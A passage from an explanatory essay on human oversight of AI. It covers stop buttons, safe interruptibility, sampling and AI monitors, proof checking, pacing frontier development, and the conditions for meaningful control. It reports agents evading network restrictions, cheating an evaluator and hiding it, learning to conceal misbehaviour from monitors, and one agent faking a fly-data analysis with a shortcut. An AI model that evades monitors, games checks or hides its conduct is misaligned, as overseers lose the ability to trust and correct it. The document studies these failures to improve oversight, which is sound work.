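This gives *W* ≈ 5.8, so going outside is worth 0.9 × 5.8 ≈ 5.2. The robot stays inside because that is less than 6. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not. They also made Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change to its learning rule. During an interruption, the rule uses an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it.

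The proofs for these two methods assume that the environment has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation forever. These are strong assumptions, since a real warehouse robot can fall down the stairs and be unable to try any action again.

The stop button also can't be completely reliable while the agent is learning. If people always interrupted the robot in the rain, it would never learn what it could do in those conditions. In the proofs, the agent can therefore ignore some commands, with a probability that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Under one schedule the proofs allow, an agent could still ignore about 7% of commands after a million steps. Whether it ignores the command is random at each step, so holding the button down would soon stop it, but one more step may do irreversible damage.

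Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment, but no real computer could run such an agent. They left open whether the result also holds for policy search, in which a program adjusts its behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models with such methods, so the result doesn't show that today's AI agents are safely interruptible.

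Interruptions are harder to handle when several agents learn together, because stopping one agent can change what the whole group learns. If people often stop one robot in the rain, for example, a second robot may learn to take over its route. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem.

### Designing a stop

A company should test a system's safe state by stopping the system during ordinary work and restarting it. For an AI agent, the test should show what happens to half-finished tasks and whether any programs the agent started keep running after the stop. Engineers can divide a job such as moving a database into short steps that each leave the data usable, so that stopping between steps does no harm. Orseau and Armstrong suggested that an agent could also prepare for an interruption it knows about in advance, though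 they thought this might need a different solution from theirs.

Partial stops are useful when a complete stop would do too much harm. A company can block an agent's payments but still let it answer customers, much as Amazon's engineers switched off automatic failover but kept the load balancers running. Staff need to know the right order for shutting parts down. If they shut down the logging before the agent, they lose the record of its last actions.

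The stop should also work without the cooperation of the system it stops. The *STPA Handbook* describes pilots who normally brake through an automatic controller but can bypass it and apply the brakes directly. Similarly, staff can cancel an AI agent's passwords and cut its network connection from a separate system the agent can't reach. This works even if the agent ignores a message to stop, though it won't halt work the agent can do offline.

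Someone also has to use the stop. According to the handbook, letting several operators abort an operation without going through a chain of command can speed up the response, but each may then assume that another will act. To avoid this, a company can let everyone on duty stop the system and make one named person responsible for deciding. That person needs a written rule, such as disconnecting the system after five minutes if nobody has found the cause. At Knight, that rule would have ended the trading about 40 minutes earlier.

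## Overseeing systems that change faster than people can review

One decision can stop a system, but most oversight happens while the system keeps running. Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000 actions an hour, and a careful reviewer needs 90 seconds to check one. The reviewer can check 40 an hour, so the other 960 go ahead unchecked. With 24 more reviewers, the company could check every action, but it would fall behind again as soon as it added more agents.

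### The law of requisite variety

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, worked out how much an overseer has to be able to do. Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. He used the word *variety* for the number of different states something can be in, or the number of different things it can do. The *law of requisite variety* applies to any person or device that tries to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. It assumes that a given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. In that case:

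number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby's principle that only variety can destroy variety means that a supervisor needs enough different responses to handle the different ways a system can fail. Suppose the agents can go wrong in 12 ways and their supervisor can only pause them, restore the previous version or lower their spending limit. However the supervisor matches these three responses to the faults, at least one response must cover four or more faults, and those faults will lead to at least four different outcomes. The supervisor needs at least 12 responses to get the same acceptable outcome every time.

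The assumption fails when one response works against many faults. If pausing the agents leaves the company safe whatever went wrong, a pause button is enough for all 12 faults. An aircraft crew can't pause the aircraft in flight, so they need many more responses.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that anyone in control needs: requisite variety, the ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, and parts whose goals agree with the overall goal. Variety here includes the responses available to the overseer, how strongly and how often the overseer can intervene, and whether the overseer's decisions use all of that capacity. By this measure, the reviewer in the example lacks requisite variety even with a perfect response ready for every fault, because 960 actions an hour pass without a decision.

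A company can respond by limiting what the system can do. If the agents can pay refunds only up to $50, and only to the card the customer used, many kinds of mistake become impossible, but the agents also can't fully refund a customer who has a valid claim to $60.

The alternative is to let each of the overseer's decisions cover many actions. Suppose one refund in a batch of 1,000 is for the wrong amount. A reviewer who opens them one at a time will need about 500 checks on average to find it. A reviewer who can compare the total for any group of refunds with the total the company owed needs only ten, because each check halves the number of refunds that could be wrong. But comparing totals would not reveal a refund of the right amount sent to the wrong customer.

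### Loops inside loops

Engineers often amplify an overseer by putting a fast automatic loop inside slower human ones. The software handles individual events, and people adjust the software's goals and limits. For agents that issue refunds, the arrangement might look like this:

| Loop | How often it runs | Who decides | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | Every second | Software | Blocks refunds over the limit and pauses an agent after five suspicious ones |
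| Middle | Every week | Supervisors | Look at the results and adjust the limits |
| Outer | Every few months | Managers | Decide how many wrong refunds are acceptable and how fast the agents' behaviour may change |

Chin and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones. They note that a person can lose control at a lower level and still have it at a higher one. For example, a supervisor who can't explain a particular refund may still keep total refunds within budget.

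The hierarchy works only if the goals fit together. An agent whose goal is to clear all claims by 5 p.m. can reach it by approving every claim, which defeats the managers' goal. Goals at the same level can also clash, such as when one group of agents tries to cut refunds while another tries to win back unhappy customers.

People in the outer loops still have to act in time. Suppose the agents learn from experience which claims to accept. Supervisors review the results once a week and need another week to change a rule, so a correction can arrive 14 days after a problem begins. If the average refund grows by 10% a day, it will almost quadruple in that time. The delay is then well past 1.44 doubling times, the point at which steering becomes impossible. If the software caps growth at 2% a week, much like a rate limit in a cloud service, the average will rise by 4%. But the cap limits only the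 average refund, so the agents could keep the average steady and still accept more fraudulent claims.

### Checking a sample

Supervisors in the middle loop can learn what the agents are doing by reading a random sample of their actions. Suppose the software gives each of the 1,000 actions in an hour a 4% chance of selection, so the reviewer sees about 40. Assume also that the reviewer recognises every fault. The chance of missing a fault that occurs *n* times is then 0.96 to the power *n*:

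| Times the fault occurs | Chance that the reviewer misses it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 2% |

On average, a fault will happen 25 times before the reviewer sees it. If each occurrence costs the company $5, it loses about $125 before anyone notices, which may be less than the cost of more reviewers. If the fault deletes the customer database, even one occurrence is unacceptable. Sampling suits faults that recur and do a little harm each time, but it offers almost no protection against a single irreversible act.

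Real reviewers also overlook faults in what they review. In Anthropic's classifier study, testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer who recognised faults at that rate would have a 76% chance of missing the fault that occurs 50 times.

The reviewer can do much better by treating irreversible actions separately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covered almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% were judged irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, the refund agents would take eight irreversible actions an hour. The reviewer could check all eight before they ran and use the other 32 checks on a random sample of the rest. A single irreversible mistake, which would go unchecked 96% of the time under random sampling alone, would then always be checked. The chance of missing the reversible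 fault that occurs 50 times would rise only from 13% to 19%.

This depends on software that can identify irreversible actions, and a command that runs a script may not show what the script does. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is also an estimate by an AI model that judged each action with limited context. Almost half of those actions were software work, so a company in a different business would have to measure its own rate.

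### What people do when they can't keep up

The same study shows how programmers change their supervision as they get used to an agent. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approval prompts in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

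Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

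Watching gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Bainbridge thought nobody could watch a quiet display for more than half an hour. Among agents that customers had built, people were involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

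Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help a person who isn't watching, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

Anthropic concluded that regulators should look at whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells AI agents and would benefit from such a rule. The poor results of approval prompts support its case against requiring approval, but showing that people can intervene is much harder than counting approvals.

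*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review as output grew at a mid-sized software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer within a year by using AI. Output rose from 21.2 changes a month per active developer to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The researchers cautiously attribute a factor of 1.46 to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once and may have had other causes.

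| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company made 3.1 times as many code changes as before, partly because more people were writing code, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

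The share of changes that undid an earlier one did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. But engineers undo a change only after someone notices a problem with it, and the measure misses code that works now but will be hard to repair later. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

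*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code review in open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate stayed level throughout. For developers who came to run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Because their rate was already lower at the start, people who skip review may also be the ones most drawn to running fleets.

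### AI that monitors AI

An AI monitor can read every action instead of a sample. At the error rates Anthropic reported for its classifier, a monitor would miss a single dangerous action 11% of the time, compared with 96% for the reviewer who checks a random sample. It would raise about four false alarms per 1,000 actions, so a person who can check 40 an hour could in principle handle the alarms from nearly 10,000 actions in that time.

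A reviewer who checks a random sample may miss a fault by chance, but has a new chance to catch it each time it occurs. A monitor that doesn't recognise a certain kind of fault may miss it all 50 times. If the agent comes from a similar model, it may also fail to recognise the fault, and a second monitor built on the same model as the first adds little.

An agent may also work against its monitor. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got round network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. After OpenAI wiped the message board they had been using, they built another within days of the tests restarting. Penalising an agent whenever the monitor flags its behaviour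 can make this worse, because the agent may learn to hide its misbehaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up.

There is little evidence on how well AI review replaces human review in ordinary work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools took over much of the reviewing and the share of reversed changes stayed flat. But people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes, so the result can't show what the AI tools would have caught on their own.

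The monitor needs checking too. If a second AI checks it, that AI also needs checking, so the final check must be something that fails in a different way, such as a fixed limit or a person who reads a random sample of the actions the monitor let through. The person can find recurring faults that the monitor can't detect, while the monitor catches most of the one-off faults that would be missing from the sample.

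A sample can also set an upper limit on the monitor's error rate, though not a very low one. Suppose the reviewer reads 1,600 approved actions in a 40-hour week and finds nothing wrong. The "rule of three" divides three by the number of checks, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.19% of the approved actions are faulty. The agents took 40,000 actions that week, so as many as 75 could still be faulty.

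The company can learn more by planting known faults, as some researchers suggest for human reviewers, but this tests only for the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of. A monitor also can't check records that never reach it, which is why Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. Even if a monitor had sounded an alarm in May, someone would still have had to work out why.

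### Proofs that a machine can check

For some software, people can avoid sampling by asking for a proof. A person writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. An AI system writes the program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before.

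The checker accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't matter how clever or untrustworthy the author of the proof is. The checker can also be a small program that experts have examined for years, so the chain of monitors can end there. When the code changes, the AI system has to supply a new proof, which the checker can test without a person. People need to step in only to change the specification.

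Most software has no such proof, because experts have had to write proofs by hand, which is slow and expensive. An AI system that writes them could make the method affordable for many more programs.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose an AI system proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to a million characters. The proof covers more inputs than anyone could test, but it doesn't cover longer inputs or show that the program's answers are right.

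The reviewer's job becomes finding what the specification left out. For example, if a specification only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A missing requirement like this is easier to spot in two lines of specification than in 2,000 lines of code, but spotting it takes a different skill from ordinary code review. The AI system must not be able to edit the specification, or it could make a difficult proof easy by weakening what it has to prove.

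Proofs work for properties that people can define exactly, such as freedom from memory errors, access rights and spending limits. A company could prove that its refund software never pays out more than the customer paid. No one has a mathematical definition of a fair refund or a misleading e-mail, so people or imperfect monitors still have to check for those.

### Slowing the system down

Overseers who still can't keep up can slow the system instead. Pacing reduces the harm done during a given delay in the control loop because the system changes less in that time, whereas a faster alarm shortens the delay itself.

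In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. The main worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build still better ones. The outside evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

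*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety and security work wasn't good enough by January. The Straits Times reported that staff used the time to help fix over 18,000 security issues.

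Anthropic also adopted a waiting rule as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these steps would gain. Its model of AI progress gives these median delays for waits that every new model has to observe, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*:

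| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

In the same forecasting model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse than the one they can't use during the wait.

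All these figures come from one forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for estimating how many days each one gains. They are consistent with Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial, because Amodei compares the delay with the lead of one American company over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A six-week delay can use up much of that lead even if it gives the world very little extra time.

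Whether a wait is long enough also depends on how long the checks take. Two weeks may be enough to run a set of prepared tests, but OpenAI needed about two months to understand what its agents were doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each AI company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and one team needs 90 days to check each. The team will finish checking the sixth model 240 days after the company built it, and the delay will keep growing.

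*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period before a developer can use a model internally, which an outsider could verify. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor and then use the model only for safety tests for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The auditor could release a model early to deal with a specific emergency. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give the developer a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. A fixed wait ends on schedule even if the tests have found a problem. Extending the wait until the model passes would avoid this, but the safeguard would then depend on who decides that the model has passed.

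Some critics want AI companies to stop development rather than slow it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop. Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would allow time for negotiations with China. Lifland expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. If the talks failed, Lifland would want companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

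Amodei considers a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose benefits such as new medical treatments. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same difficulty between companies, since no company can make its competitors slow down with it. This is a strong argument against expecting one company to hold back for long, but a weaker one against a law that binds all of them. A national law, though, would still not bind foreign rivals.

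Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has really slowed down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished training one set of models and reached a natural gap before the next. Another commenter pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work.

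Companies that only use AI agents face an easier choice. Slowing the refund agents to 40 actions an hour would let one reviewer check everything, but it would also remove most of the reason for having them. The company can instead slow changes to the system, except for urgent security fixes, where delay does more harm. The agents could then keep taking 1,000 actions an hour, but someone would have to check a new model or a higher spending limit before it took effect.

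## How to tell real control from its appearance

A company can name a reviewer, install a stop button and limit how fast its AI agents change, and still have nobody who could prevent a serious mistake. On paper, this oversight can look the same as oversight that works. Researchers have proposed several sets of conditions for telling the two apart, and a small case from a biology laboratory shows how those sets differ.

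### One fly in place of a group

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe a laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small nearby light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages those figures across the group. The agent instead copied the values from one fly with plenty of data and used them for all the others.

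That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's numbers fell within the range the team had set for a correct answer. The team found the shortcut only because it also reviewed how the agent had worked. With different flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result.

Suppose another laboratory uses this agent for real research. A biologist has to approve each result before publication but sees only the final numbers. Passi and Singh would ask whether the biologist knows enough about what the agent can and can't do, and can observe its actions, control how it works, and intervene in time when it fails.

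*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs. Two are *causal power*, the ability to change what happens, and *epistemic access*, enough understanding of the situation to know what to do. The other two are *self-control*, which means being alert and free to act, and *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

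In the debate about autonomous weapons, many governments wanted "meaningful human control", but nobody had defined it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. *Tracking* means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* means its actions lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who was in a position to understand what it could do.

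| Source | Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passi and Singh | Knowledge | Partly | The biologist knows the right method but not that the agent takes shortcuts |
| | Observation | No | The final numbers don't show how the agent got them |
| | Control | Partly | The biologist can reject a result but can't set the method |
| | Timely intervention | No | There is time to reject the result but no visible reason to |
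| Sterz and colleagues | Causal power | Yes | A rejection keeps the result out of print |
| | Epistemic access | No | Nothing on the screen shows the fault |
| | Self-control | Yes | The biologist is rested and free to decide |
| | Fitting intentions | Unclear | The biologist may mainly want to publish quickly |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking | No | The agent ignored the scientists' reason for measuring every fly |
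| | Tracing | Unclear | Someone must have understood the agent's limits when the laboratory adopted it |

The weakness appears in all three sets, even though the biologist has full power to say no. Passi and Singh find that developers often provide ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what an agent did.

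One extra line beside the fly result, such as "flies measured: 1 of 20", would help the biologist more than a complete log, which could take too long to read. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading.

That line would be useless to a biologist who didn't care whether the result was sound. Only Sterz and colleagues make motivation a separate condition. Their example is a hiring manager who has to check an AI system for unfairness but whose main job is to invite only the strongest candidates. The two duties conflict if correcting an unfair result means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

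Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven differ most from the others because they don't require anyone to step in at the time. Under their conditions, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have no meaningful control. An automatic trip on a chemical reactor may be under meaningful control with nobody watching, because it responds to the pressure that engineers care about and those engineers can answer for its design. But the trip has one simple purpose. An agent that answers customers would have to respond to many reasons, some of them conflicting, so tracking is much harder to establish.

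None of these conditions has a numerical threshold. Sterz and colleagues leave terms such as "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effectiveness as how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A single case can't show that reduction. The fly result was correct, for example, so careless approval would have done no visible harm. The conditions help a company find weak points in its oversight, but it has to measure results over many cases to learn whether the oversight works.

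### Blame without control

If the biologist approved a bad result, colleagues would probably blame the biologist. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

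One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the automation handed control to the pilots. The two in the cockpit had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

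Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the plane was now at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to cause the stall. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish argues that certification also shifts blame toward pilots. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover fails, only the pilot appears to be at fault.

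The same pattern appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Before investigators had published any of this, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the fault, and that the public heard of the accidents only after months of investigation. An operator is more likely to be blamed when the accident makes headlines at once and the operator was visibly in charge.

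The accidents Elish studied show that a company can't treat the presence of a responsible operator as evidence that the operator had control. A few well-known cases can't show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish studied how the public and official reports assign blame, not legal liability.

### When an oversight rule protects a bad system

An oversight rule can do harm before any accident if it leads people to accept a system they would otherwise reject. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that a person be free to depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input.

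An agency can avoid the first kind of rule by having someone click "approve". Green argues that the other two fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants and detained them. Explanations don't reliably help, since they can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

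Green's clearest example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the program and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. If it is allowed to, the court should have examined whether the program was good enough, because a warning to the judge does not improve the program.

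The human reviewer also gives an agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, detectives had to reject 24 of every 25 matches, a task the department's leaders had chosen to give them.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" with the green labels companies put on polluting products. The paper advises readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports it.

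Green's evidence is strongest for predictions about people, such as who will reoffend, where even experts often can't tell a good prediction from a bad one. It applies less well to a plant operator who responds to one clear alarm with one practised action. Green also mentions a counterexample, in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence still justifies making whoever relies on human review prove that it works, though it doesn't show that such review always fails.

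Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that any planned human oversight is effective. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Some uses would be rejected however good the evidence on oversight was, because a system with an unjust purpose would still be unjust if a reviewer corrected all its errors.

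### Why a named person can still help

Green's evidence is about how well reviewers catch errors, but a named, accountable person can be valuable even if they catch few. Someone who has wrongly lost a benefit needs a person who can explain the decision and has the authority to reverse it. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in a way that serves justice.

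Accountability can also improve a system before anyone uses it. A manager who will have to answer for an AI system has a reason to ask how often it fails, to demand enough reviewers, and to refuse to deploy it if the answers are poor. The software maintainer who rejected an AI agent's harmful code in July 2026 was responsible for the project and free to refuse it.

These benefits depend on choosing the right person. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they can affect it, understand the situation and control their own actions. Naming a junior reviewer who lacks these abilities creates a "moral crumple zone", where the reviewer takes the blame for failures they had little control over. A company should name both the reviewer and the manager who chose the system and can withdraw it, and write down what each can decide.

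Accountability can also discourage overseers from intervening when they should. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it. A company could reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that overseers can't count on avoiding paperwork by approving.

### What Article 14 demands

The European Union has put much of this into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

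According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider either builds them into the system or specifies them for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these measures must enable the overseer to do five things, which Sterz and colleagues relate to their own conditions:

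| The overseer must be able to | Related condition |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control |
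| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Causal power and self-control |

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find little in the law about the overseer's intentions. They also point out that the list in Article 14 covers the system's output but not its input, although an overseer who doesn't know the input may be unable to judge the output.

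These duties have not yet taken effect. Article 14 was due to apply to the first group of systems on 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay it. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that repairs a company's website would normally belong to neither group.

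The law requires companies to *enable* people to oversee a system "effectively", but doesn't specify how effective that oversight must be. Technical standards should supply some of the detail, and courts will ultimately decide.

A workshop exercise shows how a rule requiring human checks can leave people without the means to follow it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) told psychologists and computer scientists that university rules required a human to check an AI system's grading, then gave them 20 minutes to check 82 test answers. That left less than 15 seconds per answer, including the time to compare it with the sample solution. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. In the exercise, the person checking was qualified and had the authority to change every grade, but did not have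 enough time.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance checks ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer and a stop button exist. Auditors at the Buncefield oil depot confirmed that the safety systems existed but not that they worked.

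Approval rates record what reviewers do, but they don't show whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose two reviewers receive the same 1,000 decisions by an AI system, ten of which are wrong. One reads them all and rejects the ten wrong ones, while the other rejects ten at random without reading any. Both approve 99%, but the one who didn't read them has about a 90% chance of catching no errors.

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that human review is a formality. Green objects that more overrides won't fix a poor algorithm, because people's overrides tend to make decisions worse. A 5% rejection quota wouldn't help either, since someone reviewing 1,000 decisions could meet it by rejecting 50 at random, even if most of those decisions were correct. An approval rate is informative only if the company also knows how many decisions were wrong and which of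 those the reviewer caught.

### Tests that can fail

A useful test of oversight has a pass mark that the company sets in advance and might miss. The test should also cover the whole arrangement, including the screen, the workload and the rules about who may decide.

A company can plant known faults in the work that reviewers receive and count how many they catch. Some of the faults should look right, like the fly result. Passi and Singh describe another fault from the same laboratory that would suit this test. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment.

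Planted faults should be about as rare as real ones, because reviewers who find faults often will read more carefully than usual. This makes the test slow. To plant 50 faults at a rate of one in 1,000, a company needs about 50,000 ordinary actions. One programmer who reviews 100 actions a day would take two years, but 50 programmers would take ten working days. If they catch 45 of the 50 faults, their true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%. The company also has to count false alarms.

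Timed drills test whether people can act before harm occurs. Drills for plant operators have often started when a supervisor hands over a card describing the alarm, so they don't measure how long operators take to notice it. A fuller drill starts with an unannounced simulated fault, sometimes at night, and ends when the last harmful action would have stopped. Suppose the limit is 15 minutes. The person on duty notices the fault after four minutes, waits 20 for a manager's permission and needs one more to stop the system. The response takes 25 minutes, ten over the limit, and the remedy is to let the person on duty stop the system without asking permission.

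A drill can also expose what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody considers. Planning the drill may reveal others if nobody can say who is allowed to press the button.

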